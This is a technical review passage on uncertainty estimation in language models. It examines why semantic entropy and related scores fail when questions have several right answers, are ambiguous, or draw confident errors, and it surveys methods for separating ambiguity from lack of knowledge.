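Neither term is the entropy of the model's own answers, H(p), which is what semantic entropy estimates. When a question has one right answer, H(p) and the KL term tend to rise and fall together. When it has several, they can come apart completely, as three imaginary models show:

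| Answers to the fire-triangle question | Right answers | H(p) | KL(p* ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat 0.35, fuel 0.36, oxygen 0.29 | 100% | 1.09 | 0 |
| Water 0.35, smoke 0.36, ash 0.29 | 0% | 1.09 | 3.51 |
| Always heat | 100% | 0 | 1.90 |

The KL values again use 0.01 as the probability of any right answer that the model never gives. The model that names the real components has the same entropy as the one that answers water, smoke or ash, although the first is always right and the second is always wrong. The model that always answers "heat" is also always right, but its KL term is 1.90 nats because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense measures the distance between two distributions, not the chance that an answer is wrong.

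Replacing entropy with another formula would not solve the problem, because no function of p can separate the two terms. To prove this (Proposition 3.3), Tomov and colleagues take any distribution p over K answers, where K is at least 2, and any score f(p):

1. Suppose the reference distribution happens to equal p. The KL term is then zero, so the model has no epistemic uncertainty.
2. Suppose instead that the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely. The KL term is then −log of that answer's probability. The smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K, so the KL term is at least log K.
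3. The score f(p) is the same in both cases, because p is the same.

For example, suppose a model answers two questions with the same probabilities: 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. If the question is to name one component of the fire triangle, all three answers are right and the KL term is zero. If the question is which component a carbon dioxide extinguisher mainly removes, only oxygen is right, and the KL term is −log 0.29, or 1.24 nats. Every score based on p alone is the same for both questions.

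The proposition covers only scores computed from p alone. It does not rule out methods that reword the question, add information to the prompt or learn from labelled examples. Tomov and colleagues point out that a user who knew that a question had K equally good answers could calculate the KL term exactly from p. Usually, though, the user doesn't know how many right answers there are.

### The same subject with one right answer or several

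The proof shows that the scores can fail, but not how badly they fail in practice. Comparing ordinary trivia with a separate set of multi-answer questions would not settle this, because the two sets would also differ in subject and difficulty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reduces this problem by using 539 questions, each in three matched versions.

The researchers started with 592 questions from Yang and colleagues, each with a list of correct answers. For the single-answer version, they chose one answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only that answer was correct. For the multi-answer version, any one item from the list is correct, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the underspecified version, they removed a key detail from the single-answer question. In an example from their instructions to GPT-5, a question about the first club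 to win three named European football competitions has the names replaced with "those tournaments". Graduate students checked every question, and the researchers dropped all three versions if any one failed. GPT-5 often failed to remove the right amount of detail, so the students edited 218 of the 592 underspecified questions and rejected another 26.

The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, with GPT-5 judging the answers. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose a user discards answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain. If the score is useful, the share of correct answers among those that remain will rise. Plotting this share against the fraction discarded gives a curve, and PRR compares the area A under it with the areas for random and perfect discarding:

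PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

If the areas were 0.82 for the score, 0.70 for random discarding and 0.90 for perfect discarding, the PRR would be 0.12/0.20, or 0.6. A PRR of 1 means the user discards all the wrong answers first, and 0 means the score is no better than chance. The researchers stopped the curve at 75% of answers discarded because discarding nearly all of them is impractical.

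All 16 scores, averaged over the five models, did worse when several answers were right. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The score from asking the model for the probability that its answer was correct had been one of the best, but it fell from 0.611 to 0.262. The multi-answer questions were not harder overall. Accuracy on them was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for the three smaller models and 3 to 4 points lower for the other two.

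The average hides large differences between models. These are the PRR values for semantic entropy:

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 |

Llama 3.3 70B accounts for nearly two thirds of the average fall. Four of the 16 scores improved slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, and seven improved for Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers suggest that smaller models may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it, while larger models have learned several and alternate between them. The figures for GPT-4.1 are less certain than the others because it gave only 28 wrong answers on the single-answer questions and 44 on the multi-answer ones.

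Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, found further evidence for this explanation. They used the same templates to write 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Questions from one template are requests to name a person who won a certain award between two given years, so a wider range of years allows more answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its confidence, measured by semantic entropy, fell from 60.8 to 45.2 on a scale of 100. A simpler confidence score based on agreement fell by about 15 points for this model but by only 6 for the 8B version. The larger models also gave substantial probability to more distinct answers.

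Even when right answers varied, wrong ones tended to vary more, so the scores still helped tell them apart. When Wang and colleagues mixed questions with different numbers of right answers, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.789 to 0.725. The average over the five models in *Why Don't You Know?* fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

*Why Don't You Know?* also includes a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The test covers five scores but not semantic entropy, because these models' token probabilities are not available. All five scores did worse on the multi-answer questions. The eigenvalue score fell from 0.729 to 0.405 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.506 to 0.314 for GPT-5.6. The problem therefore also affects reasoning models, but this test doesn't show how large it is for semantic entropy.

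The loss depends partly on asking for only one answer. Yang and colleagues had models list all the right answers, and compared five responses to each question. They counted a list as correct if more than half of its items were right. On factual questions, agreement between the lists predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.810 for single-answer questions. A model asked for the components of the fire triangle can list the same three every time, so the different right answers appear within each response instead of between responses.

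### Estimating the true distribution from Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues wanted to compare the scores with the KL term itself instead of marking answers as right or wrong. This requires a numerical p* for every question. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, reworded them to request one answer, and built two new datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini chose a keyword from the question. For a question about the founder of Apple, this would be "Apple".
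2. The researchers searched about 65 million short passages from the English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and one of the right answers.
3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact in question. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the CEO of Apple contains the right words but doesn't state that he founded it.
4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability in p*. The fire-triangle shares come from 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen.

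They discarded any question that had a right answer with no passages, which left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*. They then used concordance, the same measure as on TriviaQA, to test how well the scores rank questions by their KL terms. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, which has no training in following instructions, semantic entropy had a concordance of 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on MAQA* and 0.66 on AmbigQA*. Across six models, its concordance ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA* and from 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA*. Probes also did much worse on these datasets than on TriviaQA.

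The advantage of larger Gemma 3 models on TriviaQA also reversed on MAQA*, where the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often don't know any of the right answers and respond arbitrarily, so high entropy is still associated with not knowing the answer. This association disappears in larger models because they know more of the answers.

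Semantic entropy could still have been useful for finding wrong answers despite these near-chance results, because concordance doesn't measure correctness. A model that always answers "heat" has zero entropy and a high KL term, so it lowers the concordance even though it is always right. This probably affects the results for models trained to follow instructions, whose entropy was zero for most questions, including many with several right answers. It may also help explain why the AUROC values around 0.72, which do measure correctness, look so much better.

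The reference distributions are also questionable. For a request to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, Wikipedia gives 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, even though both answers are equally correct. Likewise, the number of times Wikipedia mentions a diabetes drug does not measure how suitable the drug is for a patient. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, and they use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution, even with unlimited data.

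Counts from two other large text collections gave similar results, and the concordance for Gemma 3 12B on MAQA* stayed between 0.53 and 0.55. The choice of text therefore made little difference, but this doesn't show that text frequency is the right standard. Some of the counts are also small. For instance, the 88 passages about the fire triangle are too few to distinguish the estimated shares from equal thirds. The proposition holds for any p*, so neither problem affects it.

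### When an unclear question makes the samples agree

A question with several right answers can make a knowledgeable model look uncertain, and an underspecified question can make a model look more certain than it should. If the model interprets the question the same way every time, its answers agree and don't show that the asker may have meant something else. Suppose half of the people who ask a question mean one thing and half mean another, and the model answers the first reading 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The entropy of its answers is only 0.20 nats, but it gives people the answer they wanted just half the time.

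Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B which religion has the most followers in Africa, a question whose answer depends on the source and the year. The prompt said that there were several answers, but the model replied with "Christians" and a misspelt "Christianity", which are the same answer.

The underspecified questions in *Why Don't You Know?* show the same pattern on a larger scale. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time, partly because the prompt limited replies to one sentence containing only the answer. The uncertainty scores didn't reveal the problem either, since they were generally lower for answers to underspecified questions than for wrong answers to clear ones. When the researchers mixed underspecified questions with single-answer ones, and counted any definite answer to an underspecified question as wrong, the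 PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.444.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always commit to one answer when asked to respond. Repeating the original question therefore fails to reveal ambiguity that the model could often identify if asked about it directly.

Some unclear questions make the samples vary. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of how many levels Pac-Man has, for which the accepted answers are 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). An error predictor trained on semantic entropy gave this question a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer because the samples varied. Across the AmbigQA questions, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because ambiguity makes the answers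 to some questions vary but has no visible effect on others.

False agreement also occurs in programming, where two answers count as the same if the programs behave alike. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on underspecified versions of tasks from several programming benchmarks, including MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. All ten sampled programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. The problem persisted for a large fraction of tasks when the researchers increased the number of samples from 5 to 25.

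## Telling several right answers from a lack of knowledge

No score computed from the answer distribution alone can distinguish several right answers from guesses. Researchers have therefore looked for extra information in clarified versions of the question, the model's responses to earlier answers, training data with two answers per question, and human labels that mark questions as ambiguous.

### Clarifying the question

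Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have one language model write several clarified versions of a question. The model under test answers each version several times. The method then pools all the answers and splits their entropy into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

Here x is the original question, C is the clarification, and Y is the answer. The last term is the average entropy of the answers within one version. The mutual information I(Y; C | x) is the remainder, and it measures how much the answers differ between versions.

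Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Suppose the method writes one version of the question for each film. A model that knows both films always names Holloway for the 1967 version and Johansson for the 2016 version, so the pooled entropy of 0.69 nats comes entirely from the difference between versions. A model that has heard of both actors but can't match them to the films names each half the time for either version. Its pooled entropy is also 0.69 nats, but all of it comes from variation within each version.

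The extra information is the clarifying model's guesses about what the asker might have meant, so the result depends on their quality. Hou and colleagues tested whether the spread between versions could identify the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications, it rose to 0.898. Much of the ambiguity in AmbigQA shows only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, which makes it hard for a model to guess.

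Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, later ran the same method with GPT-4 and got a less favourable result, an AUROC of 0.607 on AmbigQA. Their own method finds the ambiguous phrases, then clarifies them separately and together. It gives each phrase a Shapley value, which is the average fall in entropy from clarifying that phrase, taken over every order in which the phrases could be clarified. The sum of these values gave an AUROC of 0.658 on AmbigQA. On AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, the improvement was much larger, from 0.554 to 0.777.

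Hou and colleagues also suggest treating the spread of answers within each clarified version of a question as the model's lack of knowledge. This assumes that right answers vary only because the question is unclear. A request to name one component of the fire triangle is a counterexample, because it is already clear and clarifying it changes nothing. A model that answers heat, fuel and oxygen in the reference proportions still has 1.09 nats of entropy within each version, and the method would count all of it as lack of knowledge.

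Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, make this objection in general form and propose a split into three parts. They use a group of models instead of one:

- Specification uncertainty is the spread between clarified versions, which the asker can remove by saying what they meant.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the models in the group, after averaging each model's answers over the versions.
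- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of one model's answers to one clarified version.

In their tests, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications of each question or passage. Each group was either four different models or several fine-tuned copies of one small Gemma model. On AmbigQA, specification uncertainty identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, while the entropy of the answers to the original question did no better than chance. When the researchers deleted key information from a passage the models had to read, specification uncertainty reached 0.77 to 0.79, and answer entropy did nearly as well, at 0.73 to 0.78.

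The other two parts don't match their names. On AmbigQA questions with a single interpretation, residual aleatoric uncertainty predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81, compared with only 0.54 to 0.68 for epistemic uncertainty. A question with one interpretation normally has one right answer, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero. The "aleatoric" estimate must therefore mostly reflect the models' ignorance on these questions, though Vashurin and colleagues present its AUROC as a strength. This can happen whenever the models are unsure in the same way. If every model in the group answered water, smoke or ash with the same probabilities, they would not disagree, and the method would classify their uncertainty as aleatoric. The clarifications didn't help to predict errors, since the entropy of the answers to the original questions had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84.

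Tang and colleagues start from the answers instead of the question. They call a clarification valid if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also right for the original question. Their method, CircleClar, repeatedly prompts the model to list every plausible answer. For each answer on the combined list, the model writes a clarified question meant to have that answer, then answers the question several times. The method keeps the original answer only if the model repeats it often enough. For example, "Scarlett Johansson" should lead to a question about the 2016 film, and that question should lead back to "Scarlett Johansson".

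This produces a list of answers instead of a score, so it could in principle handle the fire triangle question. "Which component of the fire triangle is a gas?" meets the definition of a clarification, even though nobody who asked for any component would have meant it. Tang and colleagues compared the lists with the right answers that each model could give when asked a properly clarified question. CircleClar came closest in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and it helped smaller models most. With GPT-5.5, on 100 carefully checked questions, an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' method scored 78 and CircleClar scored 69, on a 100-point scale that rewards both finding right answers and leaving out wrong ones.

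### Showing the model earlier answers

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposes iterated prompting, which keeps the question and adds earlier answers to the prompt. The extra information comes from how the model's answer changes when the prompt does. If the model has learned the answer, it should still give that answer after a wrong one is added to the prompt. If it hasn't, it may repeat the wrong one.

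For two answers, let q(y₁, y₂) be the probability that the model first gives y₁ and then gives y₂ after seeing y₁ in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between the two:

I = Σ q(y₁, y₂) log [ q(y₁, y₂) / (q(y₁) q(y₂)) ].

The score is zero if the first answer has no effect on the second. Suppose a model has no information about which of two names is right. It gives each name half the time, and when its first answer is included in the prompt, it repeats that name with probability 0.9. The score is then 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37 nats.

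The mathematical case for the score assumes that the right answers, and their probabilities, don't depend on what anyone has said before. If so, the true probability of a pair is p*(y₁)p*(y₂), and the divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs is

KL(q(y₁, y₂) ‖ p*(y₁)p*(y₂)) = I + KL(q(y₁) ‖ p*) + KL(q(y₂) ‖ p*).

The two KL terms on the right can't be negative, so the divergence is at least I. A high score therefore proves that the distribution of the model's answers differs from the true one, even when several answers are right. The other two terms can still be large when the score is low, so a low score doesn't prove that the two distributions match.

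The assumption is reasonable for facts but much less so for conversation. Suppose a model can name all three components of the fire triangle and, when asked for one, chooses evenly among them. If the prompt already mentions heat, the model may treat the request as one for another component and choose between fuel and oxygen. If it always avoids the earlier answer this way, its score is log 1.5, or 0.41 nats, higher than that of the model guessing between two names.

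Tomov and colleagues also consider the assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when a prompt contradicts what they have learned. They tested iterated prompting on the same six models as semantic entropy, again using concordance:

| Dataset | Iterated prompting | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.69–0.90 | 0.73–0.91 |
| MAQA* (several right answers) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.52–0.59 |
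| AmbigQA* (ambiguous questions) | 0.56–0.66 | 0.57–0.67 |

The method was designed for questions with several right answers, yet on MAQA* it was close to chance and did no better than the score it was meant to improve on. The Wikipedia-based reference distributions are open to question, but they can't fully explain this result, because the method also did poorly in a test that doesn't require them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether the method's score could predict wrong answers. For Qwen3 14B, its prediction rejection ratio (0 is chance) was 0.014 on AmbigQA and 0.204 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.421 and 0.641 for semantic entropy.

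### Training on two answers to each question

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to every question, for example from two experts, and train the model to predict both. The model can see the first answer when it predicts the second. The title refers to the idea that a student who already knows the material gains nothing by copying from a neighbour.

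They explain the idea with coins. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 for two types of coin. The first type is fair. The second type is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, in equal numbers, and the model can't tell which. Its prediction is perfectly calibrated for both types, because each gives heads half the time. One toss per coin therefore can't show that the model knows everything there is to know about a fair coin but is missing something about a trick coin. Two tosses of the same coin can:

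| | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of two heads in a row | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probability of heads after seeing heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of the coin's true probability of heads | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row follows from the first two. Let P be the true probability of an answer, which may vary among questions that look the same to the model. Single answers reveal only the average of P. Two independent answerers both give the answer with probability P², so pairs also reveal the average of P². The variance of P is the average of P² minus the square of the average of P. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the trick coin.

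Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs also gets this variance right, a property they call second-order calibration. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any number of answers per question. Using more than two answers reveals details of P's distribution beyond its average and variance.

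For a single answer y, Johnson and colleagues define a confidence score:

C = p(y) / p(y after seeing y).

For the fire triangle, a knowledgeable model gives "heat" with probability 0.35, and seeing that an expert said "heat" doesn't change that probability, so C is 1. If a model gives G12C as the target of Sotorasib with probability 0.6 but knows that experts agree on such questions, it would give G12C with probability 1 after seeing one expert say it, so C is 0.6. Unlike entropy, C is high when the model's answers vary because several are right, and low when the model is guessing.

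It also guarantees that, if the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the experts would never give is at most 1 minus the average of C. Such a model would therefore give these answers at most 5% of the time if it only answered when C was at least 0.95.

The experiments support the theory on a small scale. In one, more than 50 people had labelled each image, and the models had to predict how the labels were distributed. The best pair-trained model estimated the average squared error of its probabilities at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A group of eight ordinary networks had almost the same actual error, 0.053, but the estimate based on their disagreement was only 0.014.

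In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on varied true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. When they grouped its statements by C, the share of false ones was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of texts. Such predictions would be even harder for a general-purpose chatbot. Collecting independent answers would also be harder, because web pages often repeat text from other pages.

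### Predicting ambiguity first and errors second

Staliūnaitė and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and add two small classifiers. The first estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous. It learns from labelled examples, using features of the sampled answers and the model's internal activations. The labels come from human annotators for AmbigQA and from a language model for TriviaQA. The second classifier predicts errors and has two parts, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. It combines them in proportion to a:

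error score = (1 − a) × (score for clear questions) + a × (score for ambiguous questions).

High entropy can then count as a warning for a clear question and matter less for an ambiguous one. A second version of the method uses a single error predictor and adjusts its score by an amount proportional to a. This adjustment lowered the predicted chance of error on the Pac-Man question from 73.8% to almost zero. However, the classifier gave that question only a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

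Over five models, the ambiguity classifier reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. Even these modest predictions improved error prediction. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B with the two-part classifier:

| Dataset and features | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With the ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
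| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

For semantic entropy, the classifier's imperfect predictions helped more than the labels it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the ambiguity score itself predicts errors well, because the classifier uses features that the error predictor doesn't have. Iterated prompting on TriviaQA showed the same pattern. Predicted ambiguity raised its ratio from 0.204 to 0.568, but the labels left it nearly unchanged at 0.196. Ambiguity added little when the error predictor already had all six scores. The researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used to report most of these results, so the gains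 may be somewhat overstated.

### What a successful separation would change

If one of these methods worked perfectly, a model that alternates between heat, fuel and oxygen would no longer trigger a warning. Users could set a strict limit on unexplained spread without rejecting correct answers. They would also know when to ask the model for a full list and when to clarify their question.

A model that names G12D in all ten samples would still pass most of these checks. If it also names G12D for every clarified version of the question, there is no spread to divide between ambiguity and lack of knowledge. If earlier answers don't change its response, iterated prompting gives a score of zero. CircleClar can go from G12D to a clarified question and back to G12D, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish a firmly held error from knowledge. An ambiguity classifier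 would at best correctly classify the question as clear.

Pair training could correct this error, because the model would learn from experts who say G12C. A model that was truly calibrated on pairs could not be certain of an answer that the experts never give. But the guarantee only covers agreement with the experts. If the experts in the training data all said G12D, the model would learn to say it too, and C would be 1.

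## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

A model that repeats a wrong answer, such as naming G12D in all ten samples, may have learned something false, or the prompt may lead it away from an answer it usually gets right. In a longer text, it may be building on a mistake it made a sentence earlier. A check that exposes one of these kinds of error can miss another.

### Misconceptions in the training text

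*The Confidence Manifold* gives the example of a model asserting that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital is Canberra, but many people make the same mistake. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it can learn their misconceptions along with the facts. If it gives Sydney a probability close to 1, nearly every sampled answer will be Sydney.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that people often get wrong. In one study, researchers sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and clustered them with an NLI model. The mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, so wrong answers varied slightly more, but neither group varied much. If four samples agreed and one differed, the entropy of the cluster shares would be 0.50 nats, more than four times the average for wrong answers.

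The two means differ by 0.055, about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily and the AUROC was only 0.58. The settings may explain part of the low figure, since the researchers used a lower temperature and fewer samples than Farquhar and colleagues. The paper reports AUROC values between 0.55 and 0.60 for four models: two versions of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. All four are small and old by current standards, so the test doesn't show how often the best models repeat misconceptions.

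Asking the model to check an answer doesn't solve the problem either. When asked whether answers were correct, Qwen2 7B achieved an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets covering science, common sense and fact-checking. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.48 in the same comparison and 0.64 in another. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will tend to approve that answer for the same reason it gives it. Probes trained on labelled answers did much better on TruthfulQA, but the labels give them information that repeated sampling lacks.

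### Known answers that change with the prompt

Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. In a plain question-and-answer format, the model correctly answered hydrogen chloride. When the same question followed a short introduction written as if by a child who wanted help with a school project, the model answered "hydrogen gas", with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero.

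They counted a model as knowing an answer if all six of its responses matched the reference exactly, one from greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Each prompt gave three sample questions with answers before the question itself. The researchers then added either the child's introduction or a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need half marks to pass a test. The story also contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

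They used three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the total number of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because wrong answers were rare and would otherwise have had little effect on the threshold. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

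Training Mistral 7B to follow instructions increased its confidence in wrong answers. About 20% of the base version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's confidence in its errors was about the same as the smaller 9B version's, or slightly higher.

The introductions in this experiment were unusual, so the effect might not have appeared in normal use. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more natural prompts, such as ordinary requests for help and instructions to answer accurately, which human annotators judged to be neutral. Across all the study's prompt types, including the Alice and Bob story, models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly.

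Even a request for accuracy could have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". With the natural prompts, between 9% and 43% of such errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. On TriviaQA, natural prompts led the base version of Mistral 7B to give wrong answers to about 5% of the questions it knew, and about 11% of such errors were certain by semantic entropy. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.6% of known questions. The same calculation gives about 1.8% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Confident errors of this kind are therefore uncommon, but a user who relies on low entropy can't tell them from correct answers.

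The HACK study also tested whether its definition of knowledge reflected a difference inside the model. Simhi and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the activations while the model answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions that the model had previously answered correctly six times out of six, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had got wrong all six times. The gap supports the idea that the model had stored the right answers to the first group of questions, although the method failed to correct most errors in either group.

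Some answers counted as errors may be correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples, and two of them are doubtful. When asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness". The researchers counted this as an error because the reference answer was "biodiversity", but "species richness" is the usual ecological term for this quantity. Another model changed its answer about who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker. Lockhart played her in the original series and Parker in the 2018 remake, so both answers are defensible. In the HACK study, a manual check of 40 supposed errors found only one that was essentially correct, so such cases probably don't explain most of the result.

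### False claims that lead to more false claims

In a long answer, one mistake can cause others, because each new token depends on the text so far. Suppose a model writes a biography of a little-known chemist and names the wrong university. It may then name a professor who worked there as her doctoral supervisor, a second false claim that fits the first.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for this pattern in long answers by Qwen3 models of different sizes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, split each answer into factual claims and searched the web to check them. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 74% and 80%.

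Part of this difference may arise because some passages of an answer are harder than others. If little is known about the chemist's early life, several claims in a row about it are likely to be wrong even if no error causes the next. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong removes topics that the model knows completely or not at all, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty within an answer.

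Chakrabarti then calculated semantic entropy for the first false claim in each answer and for the false claims that followed it directly:

| Qwen3 model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, follow-on claims | Number of first claims | Number of follow-on claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
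| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

The entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the follow-on claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. A user who checked only the highest-entropy claims would therefore tend to find the first mistake and miss the later ones.

The low entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeats these claims. To score a claim, Chakrabarti compared it with 25 new answers to the original prompt. An NLI model sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy over these three groups. But each new answer starts from the beginning, without the first mistake. If the new biographies name other universities, they may never mention the supposed supervisor. If none of them does, all 25 fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero. The user sees the same reassuring score as when ten samples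 all name G12D, even though none of the new answers repeats the claim.

The comparison also leaves out true claims. If their entropy falls by a similar amount later in the answer, the score could still separate true from false claims as well as before. The result shows that follow-on errors have lower entropy, but not how much worse the score becomes at detecting them.

Chakrabarti's explanation for the drop relies on a second, stronger model, which the paper calls an oracle. For each possible next token x, let p_M(x) be the probability from the model under study and p_O(x) the probability from the stronger model. Their disagreement is

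δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

Averaging δ with the first model's probabilities gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The average of δ² splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var(δ).

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". Suppose the first model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the stronger model gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.37 and the variance 0.43. If the stronger model also gave 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence and variance would both be zero. The first model's entropy is 0.33 nats in either case, so nobody can calculate the risk from that model alone.

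All these quantities rise sharply at the first false claim. The rise in the model's own entropy halves in less than one token, while the rise in the risk, measured as a standard deviation, takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. According to Chakrabarti, the model's confidence soon returns because the next words follow easily from the false claim, even though its predictions still differ from the stronger model's.

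This part of the analysis measures disagreement between models, not distance from the truth. For most of these measurements the oracle was Qwen3 14B, which can also be wrong. If both models made the same false claim with the same probabilities, the risk would be zero. The entropy figures in the table avoid this problem because they use the web-search labels, though those labels can be wrong too.

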